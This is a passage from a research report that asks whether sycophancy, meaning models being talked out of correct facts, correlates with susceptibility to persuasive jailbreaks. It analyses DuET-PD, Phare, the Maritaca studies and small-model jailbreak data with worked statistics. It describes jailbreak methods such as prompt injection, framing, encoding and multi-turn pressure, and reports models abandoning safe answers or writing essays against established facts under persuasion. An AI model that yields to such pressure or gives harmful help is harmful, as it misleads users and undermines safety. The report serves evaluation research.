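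The researchers then steered the model by adding a multiple of one direction to its activity while it generated a reply. In Qwen3 30B, steering along the direction for false agreement changed how often the model agreed with false claims by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers. The largest change in either of the other behaviours averaged 1.0 point. Steering genuine agreement changed it by 8.7 points, and steering praise changed it by 9.3, each with a side effect of 0.4 points. The separation was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering praise changed it by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9.

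These effects shrank on harder material. On questions about popular misconceptions, Qwen3 30B agreed with the user's misinformation 49.8% of the time. Steering against false agreement reduced this by only 4.5 points and changed agreement with true claims by at most 0.2 points. In longer conversations with repeated pressure, the test closest to capitulation, steering towards false agreement made the model give in only about a quarter of a turn earlier on average, and steering with the genuine-agreement direction made almost no difference.

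Vennemeyer and colleagues' results make it hard to treat sycophancy as one quantity that a developer can turn up or down. The results do not show that capitulation and failed refusals are separate, because the study did not cover refusals.

### Why models might rank alike anyway

Most of this view is compatible with a link between the two scores. If the same careful post-training strengthens both of the separate mechanisms, models would rank similarly on the two scores even without a single underlying tendency to please.

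Models do seem to differ in how readily they yield in general, even though the type of task matters more. Similarly, students' marks may depend mostly on whether an exam is easy or hard, yet the same students may come top in both. Yang and colleagues compared how their eight models ranked on different tasks using Kendall's W, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they show no overall agreement. They got 0.53. Over the seven types of question in the table, that would correspond to an average correlation of about 0.45 between any two rankings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest or second-highest adoption rate on all seven.

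The Gemini results show signs of a similar pattern. Sycophancy and failure to refuse had a correlation of 0.36 across individual responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also more sycophantic than both Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3.0 Flash in six of the seven prompt categories, including requests for unethical help, as would be expected from a change in training with broad effects. The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same judge model gave both scores and because a correlation across responses does not show that models rank similarly on the two measures.

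Behaviours that can be told apart inside a model may still change together. *Gotta Catch them all* distinguishes three kinds of agreement, based on warmth, approval-seeking and conflict avoidance. A simple classifier could tell them apart perfectly from the model's internal activity, but the three also had a large component in common, so training that weakened this component might reduce them all.

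*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) shows that an intervention can affect two behaviours even when a model represents them separately. Llama 3 8B would agree with a user who preferred cats to dogs and also with one who preferred dogs to cats. Its internal activity during this sycophantic agreement differed from its activity when it agreed with a true statement. Buchan then used the difference between the model's activity when it disagreed and when it agreed to steer it away from agreement. Sycophantic agreement fell by 89%, but agreement with established facts, such as that the Earth is round, also fell, by 14%. Training a model to resist users might be similarly imprecise and could strengthen refusals as a side effect.

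### What separate abilities would predict

If holding a fact and refusing harm are separate abilities, flip rates should depend mainly on what a model knows and can check, and attack success rates mainly on its refusal training. The two rates may still be correlated in a mixed group of old and new models, since newer ones tend to do better on both. That correlation should weaken among models of similar capability. It should nearly disappear if researchers count only answers that each model can reliably produce, because this removes differences in knowledge. If both rates instead reflected a single tendency to please, the opposite should happen, since giving up a known answer is the clearest sign of that tendency.

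If the two abilities are separate, changing one should leave the other roughly unchanged. Training a model to stand by its answers, or giving it longer to reason about a puzzle, should lower its flip rate without improving refusal under pressure, unless the training also covers harmful requests. Wang and colleagues found that lowering sycophancy did not consistently improve direct refusal. This result fits the view but does not settle the matter, because a single tendency to please would also have little effect on requests made without pressure.

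The most effective tactics should also differ. Appeals should work best against a correct answer when they make the user's claim more plausible or harder to check, and against a refusal when they make a harmful request look legitimate. Since the wording of the pressure barely affected adoption in the eight-model study, a large effect of wording on refusals would support the view that the abilities are separate.

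## Nine models persuaded on facts and on safety questions

Separate studies use different questions, pressure and scoring, so comparing their scores is a poor way to check whether models that are easily talked out of facts are also easily persuaded on safety. Tan and colleagues removed most of those differences with DuET-PD (Dual Evaluation for Trust in Persuasive Dialogues), which applies the same kinds of appeal to the same models on knowledge and safety questions and scores both in the same way. It comes closer than any other test to a matched comparison, but its safety questions are multiple-choice and never require the model to write anything harmful.

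### How the test works

The 1,300 knowledge questions come from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, with 100 from each of 13 subjects such as law, physics and psychology. The 946 safety questions come from *SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024). Its developers started with harmful requests, then had GPT-4 write safe replies and a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 write unsafe ones. People checked the replies, and each question offers three of them as options. Tan and colleagues kept only questions with exactly one safe option, which they counted as the correct answer. They set aside half of all the questions for retraining experiments, so the results below cover 650 knowledge questions and 472 safety questions.

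Each model first answered every question without pressure. A simulated user then argued over three turns for a specific wrong answer if the model had been right, or for the right answer if it had been wrong. Every message began by stating that the user's answer was correct. In one condition the user said nothing more, and in the other six the user added an appeal, for example to evidence, authority or emotion. After each turn the researchers asked the original question again, but left that exchange out of the conversation to avoid revealing the test to the model. The rates below are averages over all seven conditions after the third turn.

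GPT-4o-mini chose the wrong answers that the user would defend and wrote most of the appeals. It did worse on the safety questions, where 2.8% of its appeals failed a check that they supported the intended answer, compared with 0.3% on the knowledge questions. Other models rewrote the failed appeals, and the researchers edited fewer than 100 by hand. No people rated how persuasive the appeals were, so the misleading safety appeals may be weaker than the knowledge ones. A lower flip rate on safety questions therefore may not mean that models are harder to persuade on safety than on facts. This matters less when comparing models, since they all received the same appeals.

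### The two flip rates

On a safety question, a flip means that the model first chose the safe option and later chose an unsafe one.

| Model | Facts right at first (%) | Flip rate on facts (%) | Safe option chosen at first (%) | Flip rate on safety (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.4 | 96.65 | 72.0 | 94.16 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.5 | 95.18 | 75.4 | 80.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.7 | 89.70 | 69.9 | 75.06 |
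| Gemma 2 9B | 41.5 | 85.77 | 74.6 | 26.58 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 31.5 | 83.07 | 71.8 | 66.50 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 24.2 | 73.34 | 54.7 | 45.57 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.1 | 71.28 | 75.2 | 24.35 |
| Qwen2 7B | 40.0 | 67.75 | 54.5 | 44.08 |
| GPT-4o | 55.9 | 51.08 | 85.2 | 12.47 |

Every model flipped more often on facts than on safety questions, with average rates of 79.3% and 52.2%. Tan and colleagues write that GPT-4o kept its correct stance on only 27.32% of knowledge questions, but that is a share of all the questions, including those it first got wrong. GPT-4o kept about 49% of the answers it first got right.

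Tan and colleagues published in November 2025, but the models they tested date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models are rarely persuaded to abandon easily checked facts. MMLU-Pro questions are much harder than that, but the levels in the table are still a poor guide to current models. The relationship between the two columns could still hold even if the levels have changed, though no one has repeated the test on newer models.

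### Working out the correlation

The correlation here is calculated from the table and does not appear in Tan and colleagues' paper. Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together in a straight line, from −1 to 1:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x is a model's flip rate on facts, y is its flip rate on safety, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, 79.31 and 52.15. GPT-4o is 28.2 points below average on facts and 39.7 below on safety, so it contributes a product of about 1,120 to the top of the fraction. Gemma 2 is 6.5 points above average on facts but 25.6 below on safety, so it contributes −165. Adding up all nine products gives 2,782. The squared differences come to 1,747 for facts and 6,413 for safety:

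r = 2,782 ÷ √(1,747 × 6,413) = 2,782 ÷ 3,347 = 0.83

This is a strong correlation. Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the size of the gaps and compares only the order of the models, is slightly higher. With d as the difference between a model's two ranks and n as the number of models:

rank correlation = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 16) ÷ (9 × 80) = 0.87

Llama 3.1, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 have the three highest flip rates on both kinds of question, in the same order, and GPT-4o has the lowest on both.

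Nine models are very few. The usual way to put a range on r is to convert it to a scale on which its sampling error is roughly constant:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)) = 1.19, with a standard error of 1 ÷ √(9 − 3) = 0.41

Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives 0.39 to 1.99, which converts back to a 95% interval for r of 0.37 to 0.96. The true correlation could therefore be modest or nearly perfect. Narrowing this interval would require testing more models. Testing more questions would hardly help, because each flip rate is already based on at least 157 initially correct answers.

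### Does the correlation survive closer checks?

The interval treats the nine models as independent, but they come from five developers, four of which supplied two models each. The models also differ in ability, which could lower both rates together. The table repeats the calculation in ways that address these problems.

| Calculation | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All nine models | 0.83 | 0.37 to 0.96 |
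| Adjusted for initial accuracy on facts | 0.77 | 0.15 to 0.96 |
| Adjusted for acceptance of valid corrections on facts | 0.75 | 0.10 to 0.95 |
| Seven open models only | 0.71 | −0.10 to 0.95 |
| Five developer averages | 0.73 | −0.42 to 0.98 |

On the separate-abilities view, the correlation could arise because stronger models both know more and have had better safety training. Initial accuracy on MMLU-Pro has a correlation of −0.50 with the flip rate on facts and −0.51 with the flip rate on safety, so more knowledgeable models did flip less on both. A partial correlation removes the part of the link that runs through accuracy:

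partial r = (0.83 − 0.50 × 0.51) ÷ √((1 − 0.50²) × (1 − 0.51²)) = 0.77

Most of the correlation therefore remains, but the adjustment is crude because overall accuracy does not show which answers a model could reliably produce. The open models got only 24% to 42% of the knowledge questions right, and some of those correct answers were probably guesses. Tan and colleagues' rates do not separate guesses from known answers, so it is unclear from them whether the correlation would vanish if only reliable answers counted.

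Models might also differ in how readily they choose whatever option the user names, right or wrong. On knowledge questions, models that accepted more valid corrections also tended to accept more false ones (a correlation of 0.85), so this general responsiveness accounts for much of the flip rate on facts. After adjusting for it, the flip rates on facts and on safety questions still have a correlation of 0.75. Something else seems to connect them, although with nine models the true correlation could easily be far from 0.75.

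Comparing only the seven open models controls better for ability, because they all have between 7 and 9 billion parameters and excluding GPT-4o narrows the range of ability. The correlation falls only to 0.71, a smaller drop than the separate-abilities view would suggest. But the interval now includes zero, so the results from these seven models are also consistent with no link.

Averaging each developer's models avoids treating two versions of Llama as independent evidence. The correlation is then 0.73, but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.98, is too wide to be useful. All five estimates are positive and fairly large, which gives some support to the view that the two behaviours go together. But they all use the same nine models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. A convincing answer would need many more models from many more developers.

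### Newer versions that flipped more on both

Three developers each supplied an older and a newer version of a similar model. Comparing versions from the same developer removes many of the differences between developers, such as choice of data and general approach to safety.

| Change | Flip rate on facts (points) | Flip rate on safety (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | +1.5 | +13.6 |
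| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +22.0 | +31.0 |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | +9.7 | +20.9 |

Both rates rose in all three pairs. This is only suggestive, because if the two rates were unrelated and each was equally likely to rise or fall, they would still move in the same direction in all three pairs one time in eight. Llama's rate on facts also rose only slightly, because Llama 3 was already flipping on 95% of them and the rate could not rise much further.

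Before any persuasion, the newer Qwen and Mistral models chose the safe option much more often than the older ones. The rise in their safety flip rates is therefore hard to interpret, because the additional safe answers may have been the ones they held least firmly. Counting all the safety questions avoids this problem. The share on which a model chose the safe option at first and still chose it after three turns of pressure fell from 30.5% in Qwen2 to 17.4% in Qwen2.5, from 29.8% to 24.1% between the Mistral models, and from 14.7% to 4.2% between the Llama models.

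This result fits poorly with the idea that knowing the right answer protects a model from pressure. A better explanation is that something in the newer post-training made models follow users more readily on both factual and safety questions. Tan and colleagues suggest that more extensive preference training may have made the newer models more agreeable, but they did not test versions from different stages of training. A change in the fine-tuning examples would explain the results just as well.

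Qwen and Mistral models became easier to persuade toward both safe and unsafe answers, while Llama 3.1 was easier than Llama 3 to persuade toward unsafe answers but harder to persuade toward safe ones. On safety questions that it first got wrong, Llama 3 switched to the safe option 90.5% of the time when the user argued for it, compared with 71.7% for Llama 3.1.

### A model that yielded on facts but not on safety

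Gemma 2 9B flipped on 86% of the facts it had right but only 27% of its safe choices. A straight line fitted to the other eight models predicts a safety flip rate of about 68%. Leaving Gemma out raises the correlation from 0.83 to 0.96, but there is no good reason to do so. It would remove the only Google model, and so one of just five developers in the test, and Gemma's result is the kind expected under the separate-abilities view.

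Gemma, Llama 3 and GPT-4o-mini initially chose the safe option at almost the same rate (74.6%, 75.4% and 75.2% of the time), but they differed widely in how often they abandoned it under pressure. Llama 3 gave up 81% of its safe choices, compared with 27% for Gemma and 24% for GPT-4o-mini.

Safety training is one possible explanation. According to *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's technical report on the model, the developers filtered harmful material out of the pretraining data, then used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback to steer the model away from harmful content. The targets included dangerous instructions, harassment, sexually explicit material and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. This training could make a model hold on to safe choices without making it any firmer about history or chemistry. But other developers also give their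 models safety training, and nobody has tested whether a difference in that training explains why Gemma and Llama differ.

None of the nine models showed the opposite pattern of flipping rarely on facts but often on safety questions. The models that flipped least on facts all flipped at fairly low or moderate rates on safety questions. This is compatible with the models sharing a tendency to yield, and some developers having added protection against it for safety questions.

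### Retraining one model to resist

Tan and colleagues also tried to fix the most easily persuaded model, Llama 3.1 8B. They first added an instruction to consider evidence carefully and avoid being swayed by incorrect information. They then retrained the model with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely.

In one version of the training, called resist-only, the preferred responses rejected the user's misleading claims and kept the correct answer. A second version, Holistic DPO, added examples in which the user was right and the preferred response accepted the correction.

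| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Flip rate on facts (%) | Flip rate on safety (%) | Valid corrections accepted on facts (%) | Valid corrections accepted on safety (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.7 | 94.2 | 98.7 | 71.7 |
| With cautious instruction | 94.8 | 81.1 | 98.6 | 87.3 |
| Resist-only training | 6.6 | 0.7 | 14.4 | 1.2 |
| Holistic DPO | 73.5 | 14.0 | 89.4 | 70.3 |

Resist-only training nearly eliminated both kinds of flip, but the model then accepted only 14% of valid corrections on facts and 1% on safety. Measuring only the flip rate would miss this problem. Training on examples of both resistance and acceptance kept the model open to valid corrections and still made it much firmer on safety, but it remained easy to mislead about facts.

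For the first result, the model was trained on both knowledge and safety questions, so it could have learned to resist persuasion on each separately. The result therefore does not show that resistance to false claims carries over to safety. To show that, the researchers would have had to train the model on one kind of question and test it on the other.

The experiment shows that training can lower one rate much more than the other in the same model. Holistic DPO lowered the flip rate on safety by 80 points and the flip rate on facts by only 23, which left Llama 3.1 with a profile close to GPT-4o-mini's. Resist-only training on a fifth of the data had a similarly uneven effect, lowering the safety rate from 94.2% to 13.6% and the rate on facts from 96.7% to 72.1%.

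The likely reason is that the harmless option is always correct on the safety questions, so a model that learns to choose it will resist every misleading appeal. No such rule exists for physics or law, where the model has to know the answer. Changes in accuracy before any persuasion support this explanation. Resist-only training raised that accuracy from 72% to 90% on safety questions, while it slipped from 37.4% to 36.5% on knowledge questions. A single tendency could also explain the gap if weakening it a little shows up first on the easier questions. Even so, the size of the gap suggests that developers can make a model firm on safety questions while leaving it easy to mislead about facts.

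### Choosing an unsafe option is not giving harmful help

DuET-PD's greatest weakness as evidence about jailbreaks is its definition of a safety failure. The user claims that an unsafe option is the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, and the model fails if it selects that option, whereas a persuasive jailbreak succeeds when the model gives the user harmful help. A model that selects the unsafe option is wrong, but it has not written any instructions and may be treating the exchange as a disagreement about the answer key. The safety half of the test could therefore be another test of capitulation, with harmful subject matter.

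The two halves also share their layout, most of their wording and their scoring method, which can produce a correlation by themselves. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 53 models ranked on dozens of benchmarks. One multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests that used open-ended requests. Across benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a scoring format had about twice as much weight in predicting how closely two benchmarks agreed as measuring the same concept (0.275 against 0.138). DuET-PD was not part of that comparison, but the similarities between its two halves probably account for some of the 0.83 correlation. The published rates are not enough to determine how much.

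Several other studies have found that multiple-choice safety results differ from open-ended ones. An early one, *Fake Alignment* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2023), tested 14 models on safety questions written in both forms. The models gave safe open-ended answers 85% to 100% of the time, but reliably chose the safe option on only 11% to 96% of the matched multiple-choice questions. Unfamiliarity with the format was not the main cause, because the models averaged 76% on ordinary science questions in multiple-choice form and 82% in open form. The researchers also trained two of the models on safe answers to the open-ended questions. Both then answered all of the open-ended questions safely, but on the multiple-choice version one gained 12 percentage points and the other lost 4.

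The gap persists in later models. *When Choices Become Risks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the same harmful requests in Chinese succeeded against GPT-4o 1% of the time in open-ended form and 31% of the time in multiple-choice form.

A model's safety judgements can also be a poor guide to its actions. *SameFact* (2026) used 300 pairs of scenarios that differed in a single fact, which determined whether a proposed action was safe. It measured how strongly that fact influenced six models when they judged the action, when they decided whether to let it go ahead, and when they chose freely what to do first. Across combinations of model and type of fact, the fact's influence on judging the action had a rank correlation of 0.82 with its influence on letting the action go ahead, but 0.47 with its influence on the free choice. Picking the safe answer in DuET-PD is more like judging an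 action than choosing one freely.

Llama 3.1 8B is the clearest evidence against treating a safety flip as a jailbreak. It abandoned 94% of its safe choices in DuET-PD, the worst result of the nine models. But *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) tested open-ended harmful requests, and both Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o refused 100% of those that used persuasion. GPT-4o-mini, which had one of the lowest safety flip rates in DuET-PD, refused 92.5%. Averaged over all 15 kinds of attack in that test, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92%, GPT-4o 87% and GPT-4o-mini 82%.

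The scores for each attack come in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests only about 40 requests per attack, and the persuasive appeals may have been too weak to separate good models from better ones. Three models are also too few to establish a new correlation. But one model picked an unsafe option on almost every question and still refused every persuasive request for harmful help, so the two measurements can differ widely.

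## What separate benchmarks and leaderboards show

DuET-PD contains no requests for harmful content, but large safety benchmarks do. A safety benchmark that also tested how the same models respond to false claims would show whether sycophancy and jailbreak susceptibility go together even when the tests for them are very different. Phare, which has grown from 17 models to 71, comes close to this.

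Giskard, which runs Phare, sells AI testing, so it has a commercial interest in finding that models are unsafe. The EU, the French public investment bank Bpifrance and Google DeepMind have helped fund the work. There is little sign that this funding biased the results in Google's favor, since most of Google's models did badly on jailbreaks.

### What Phare measures

*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the benchmark, which tested 17 models in English, French and Spanish. Two of its tests are relevant to sycophancy. In the misinformation test, the user asks a question that presupposes a false story, often one from a satirical website, and the model fails if it answers as though the story were true. In the debunking test, the user raises a false or controversial claim, such as a conspiracy theory, and the model should reject it or express doubt.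 Both tests put the claim in the user's first message, so they measure deference to a claim rather than capitulation.

In the debunking test, the researchers also varied how sure the user sounded, from "Could it be true that..." to "I firmly believe that...". In 10 of the 17 models, accuracy fell significantly, by up to 15%, when the user sounded confident. Since the claims were the same, a lack of knowledge alone cannot explain the drop.

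Phare's first version had no jailbreak test. Its harmful content test used statements from people who wanted approval for something unsafe, such as an extreme diet. A model passed if it raised the risks, suggested something safer or declined to advise. This is closer to a test of sycophancy on dangerous topics than to a jailbreak test, because the user wants approval and isn't trying to get around a refusal.

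The table shows both results for each developer. The harmful content scores come from Giskard's *Phare LLM Benchmark* (2025), a leaderboard covering the same 17 models. A higher score means a safer model.

| Developer | Models swayed by a confident user | Harmful content score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0 of 3 | 95.4 to 95.5 |
| Meta | 0 of 3 | 86.0 to 89.3 |
| Google | 2 of 3 | 91.4 to 96.8 |
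| DeepSeek | 2 of 2 | 89.0 to 92.8 |
| Mistral | 2 of 2 | 89.4 to 90.9 |
| OpenAI | 2 of 2 | 77.3 to 92.7 |
| Alibaba | 1 of 1 | 89.9 |
| xAI | 1 of 1 | 91.4 |

Across the 17 models, the rank correlation between resisting a confident user and scoring well on harmful content is 0.32. Giskard does not report this figure, which was calculated for this report from the two sets of results. Models were ranked on resistance to a confident user by the p-values from Le Jeune and colleagues' significance tests. These p-values are only a rough guide to effect size, although every model answered nearly the same number of questions. The 95% interval runs from −0.19 to 0.69, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight negative relationship to a fairly strong positive one.

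Meta's three models strongly influence this correlation, which would be 0.93 without them. A confident user did not significantly affect any of the three, yet they have three of the five lowest harmful content scores. Dropping them after seeing the result would be cherry-picking, but the change shows how much one developer can affect the result when there are only eight.

### Jailbreak resistance by developer

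Giskard later added a jailbreak module. According to Giskard's *Methodology*, it covers known attacks such as prompt injection (hiding instructions in material the model reads), misleading framing and encoding. None of these is a persuasive jailbreak as defined here, though misleading framing, such as presenting a request as academic work, comes fairly close.

Berenstein (2025), in *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, reports large gaps between developers in jailbreak resistance. Every Anthropic model resisted more than 75% of the attacks. Every Google model except Gemini 3 Pro resisted fewer than 50%, and some as few as 27%. Larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones. By July 2026 the gap between developers was widening, according to Giskard's *Choosing safer LLMs*, a promotional page for an online talk.

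These developer ranges are not enough to calculate a rank correlation between Phare's jailbreak and misinformation results. Berenstein reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were better than other models at rejecting openly stated false claims and at resisting jailbreaks that rely on framing. They were no better at handling questions that assumed something false without stating it. This suggests that models can do better on one test of deference to false claims without doing better on another. Developers had also changed the models' training in other ways, so the improvements may not be due to reasoning.

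Berenstein also compared Phare's scores with ratings from LM Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' replies. Higher-rated models generally made fewer factual errors, but the ratings had almost no link with resistance to misinformation. He suggests that people may prefer models that do not contradict them, which would fit the evidence that raters reward agreement. However, he claims in the same article that more capable models resist misinformation better, which is hard to reconcile with this result. The result is also only indirect evidence about voters, because it does not show which replies they preferred when a user was wrong.

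### Two studies that share three models

A research group at the Brazilian company Maritaca AI has studied both behaviours separately. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, tested 13 assistants on 38 topics, from abortion to the shape of the Earth. Another model played users who agreed with a claim, disagreed with it or were undecided. The researchers counted an assistant as sycophantic on a topic if it ended up siding with both the user who agreed and the user who disagreed. Most topics had no correct answer to abandon, so the test measures whether assistants mirror users' opinions.

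The simulated user either asked for the assistant's opinion or argued a case without asking for one. The median sycophancy rate was 50% when the user asked and 79% when the user argued. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-lowest rate when asked for its opinion (21.1%) but one of the higher rates when the user argued (86.8%). Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between the two rates is 0.60 (calculated for this report), even though both conditions used the same models, topics and judge. A sycophancy score and a jailbreak score from unrelated benchmarks may therefore agree poorly even if the behaviours are linked.

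In the group's other study, *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues, 2026), one model pressed another over five turns to write a persuasive essay against an established fact. The six topics included creationism, climate change and the Holocaust. Three models each took both roles, and the researchers recorded how often each wrote such an essay when pressed. Both studies used these three models, but with different versions of Claude Opus.

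| Model | Mirrored the user when asked (%) | Mirrored the user in debate (%) | Wrote the essay (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus (4.6, then 4.7) | 23.7 | 36.8 | 51 |
| Grok 4.2 | 44.7 | 63.2 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 65.8 | 92.1 | 24 |

Of the three models, Claude Opus mirrored users least and wrote the most essays. A single tendency to please would predict the opposite, but three models are too few for a meaningful correlation. Opus wrote the most whichever model was pressing it, so the result was not due to one unusually effective opponent. Writing an essay for a user does not mean endorsing its claim, however. Opus often insisted on a note saying that its climate essay was one-sided, and the judge still counted the essay. Some of the user's appeals also presented the essay as fiction, so the test did not rely on social pressure alone.

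Phare and the Maritaca sycophancy study can be compared for two developers, Anthropic and Google. In the Maritaca study's debate test, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 mirrored the user on 7.9% and 36.8% of topics, while both of Google's models did so on 86.8%. Anthropic thus did better than Google on both sycophancy and jailbreaks, which is consistent with the single-tendency view. But the comparison has only two data points, and Gemini 3 Pro, the Phare model closest to the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, was the exception among Google's models on jailbreaks.

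Other recent rankings measure either sycophancy or jailbreak susceptibility, but not both. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI ranks four leading models by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak them reliably. *FIGS* measures sycophancy and reports severe failures in 81 of 390 conversations for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 12 of 390 for GPT-6 Astra. Combining such rankings to compare the two traits would require many more models that appear in both.

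### Developers differ in how much they invest in safety

Even a strong correlation across benchmarks could come from differences between developers, since a company that takes more care over safety may improve both behaviours by separate means. Developers can greatly lower jailbreak success rates with targeted training examples, which need not affect how a model handles a disputed fact. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested 59 models of up to 5 billion parameters from 15 families. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its larger R1 model had an average attack success rate of 28.9%. Two other models of the same size, which learned from the same family of larger models but with added examples of reasoning about safety, had rates of 6.7% and 1.6%.

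Wang and colleagues also compared models given only supervised fine-tuning with versions that then received direct preference optimisation. In most cases, the versions with preference training were easier to jailbreak. MiniCPM 2B complied with 18.6% of plain harmful requests before preference training and 45.7% after. With persuasive rewording, the rates were 38.9% and 49.7%. The researchers suggest that preference data that rewards helpfulness but includes too few safety examples weakens refusals, which is similar to the mechanism in the single-tendency view. The evidence for this mechanism is mixed. MiniCPM 2B's compliance rose more on plain requests, which added no pressure to comply, than on persuasive ones. H2O-Danube 1.8B's compliance rose on persuasive requests (from 40.0% to 49.4%) but not on plain ones. The researchers did not measure sycophancy.

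Comparing models from the same company, as with the three pairs of versions in DuET-PD, controls for this. But it leaves fewer models to compare, and the remaining differences may be small.

### Capability can push the correlation either way

Differences in capability are harder to deal with because they affect different attacks in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues compared each small model's attack success rates with its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Models with higher scores tended to comply less often with plain harmful requests (rank correlation −0.71). But they tended to be more susceptible to an attack that builds up over several turns (+0.54), probably because it only works on a model that can follow a long conversation.

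Something similar seems to happen with persuasion. Qwen2.5 3B complied with 14.3% of plain requests and 45.1% of persuasively reworded ones. StableLM 2 1.6B complied with 75.7% of plain requests but only 50.3% of persuasive ones. Persuasive rewording lowered compliance in nearly all of the 22 models that complied with more than half of plain requests. Wang and colleagues found that the models that resisted complex attacks better than plain requests also tended to give the least relevant replies, which suggests that they had lost track of the request. Such a model can look resistant to persuasion without being any better at refusing.

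Capability matters for sycophancy too. *BrokenMath* (2025), which tests whether models go along with false mathematical claims, found that more capable models were generally less sycophantic, with a correlation of −0.62 between sycophancy and problem-solving ability across ten models. DeepSeek-V3.1 was an exception, as it was both highly capable and very sycophantic. With so few models, the 95% interval is wide (−0.90 to 0.02, calculated as before).

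These figures show how capability alone could produce a correlation between the two behaviours. If capability were their only connection, and the relationships were roughly linear, the correlation between sycophancy and attack success would be the product of their correlations with capability:

plain requests: −0.62 × −0.71 = +0.44

attack over several turns: −0.62 × +0.54 = −0.33

The numbers come from different models and tests, so they are only an illustration. Still, sycophantic models could appear easier or harder to jailbreak depending on the attack, even if a tendency to please has no effect on the results. A useful comparison would need to adjust for capability and report each type of attack separately, because pooled jailbreak scores could hide a real link or create a false one.

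A model's jailbreak and sycophancy scores also depend on the instructions it receives. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, ran Gemma 3 4B with 100 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer or business gives a model. Its attack success rate ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%. In *FIGS*, an instruction to put facts first reduced sycophancy in every model tested. In Keough's audit of Gemini models, a short instruction to prioritise truth over agreement cut the average sycophancy score from 2.21 to 1.16 out of 5. Two benchmarks are therefore in effect testing different models if only one uses a system prompt.

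### How many models a convincing test needs

Statisticians usually plan a study so that it has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, known as 80% power. For a correlation r, tested at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent models needed is approximately:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)))² + 3

The 1.96 sets the significance level and the 0.84 sets the power. For a true correlation of 0.5, the bottom of the fraction is 0.549:

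n = (2.80 ÷ 0.549)² + 3 = 26 + 3 = 29

Detecting a correlation of 0.3 would take about 85 models, while detecting one of 0.8 would take only 10. A test on the nine models in DuET-PD could therefore detect a very strong link but would usually miss a moderate one. A correlation of 0.3 would also be little help in predicting one score from the other, since it accounts for only 9% of the variation.

These numbers assume that each model is a separate piece of evidence. Models from one developer often share training data, methods and sometimes a base model, so testing five of them tells us less than testing one model from each of five developers. A rough correction is:

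effective number = number of models ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × a × b)

Here k is the number of models per developer, a is how similar models from one developer are in sycophancy, and b is how similar they are in jailbreak susceptibility. Both a and b range from 0 (no more alike than models from different developers) to 1 (identical). Giskard's *In-depth Analysis* of Phare covers more than 50 models and names nine developers, so k is about 5.6 for 50 models. If a and b were both 0.7, those 50 models would provide about as much information as 15 independent ones, about half the number needed to detect a correlation of 0.5.

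The value of 0.7 is only an example, and sibling models can differ a lot. GPT-5.6 Sol had 50 severe sycophancy failures in *FIGS*, about four times as many as its successor GPT-6 Astra. Testing both adds some information, but treating them as unrelated would make the interval around a correlation too narrow. If a few large developers dominated the set, the result could look precise but mostly reflect those companies.

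### Predicting jailbreaks from how similarly models behave

A sycophancy score reduces a model's behaviour to one number. Helm and colleagues instead compared models' whole replies, to see whether models that respond alike are also jailbroken at similar rates. They sent 2,622 prompts to 82 models from 24 providers and turned each reply into a list of numbers representing its content. The distance between two models was then:

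distance = √(sum of squared differences between their replies ÷ number of prompts)

The researchers predicted a model's attack success rate from the known rates of the models closest to it. They repeated this on 79 models, each time using 50 to predict the rates of the other 29.

Similar models tended to be similarly susceptible. With replies to 50 prompts, about 2% of the full test, similarity alone predicted which models were in the most susceptible quarter with a score of 0.87, where 1 is perfect and guessing gets about 0.25. Adding the share of those 50 prompts that had succeeded raised the score to 0.94. Much of the better result therefore comes from direct jailbreak testing. Similarity helped most when the researchers had only about five prompts.

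With five prompts, combining a model's behavioural similarity to other models with its sampled attack success rate also predicted its susceptibility better than the average for other models from the same provider. In another experiment, the researchers found the example of a refusal that best protected one model, then added it to prompts for other models. Attack success fell by 32.7 percentage points when the example came from the most similar model, and by 28.6 points when it came from a model by the same provider. According to a second judge, the reductions were closer, at 22.1 and 21.2 points.

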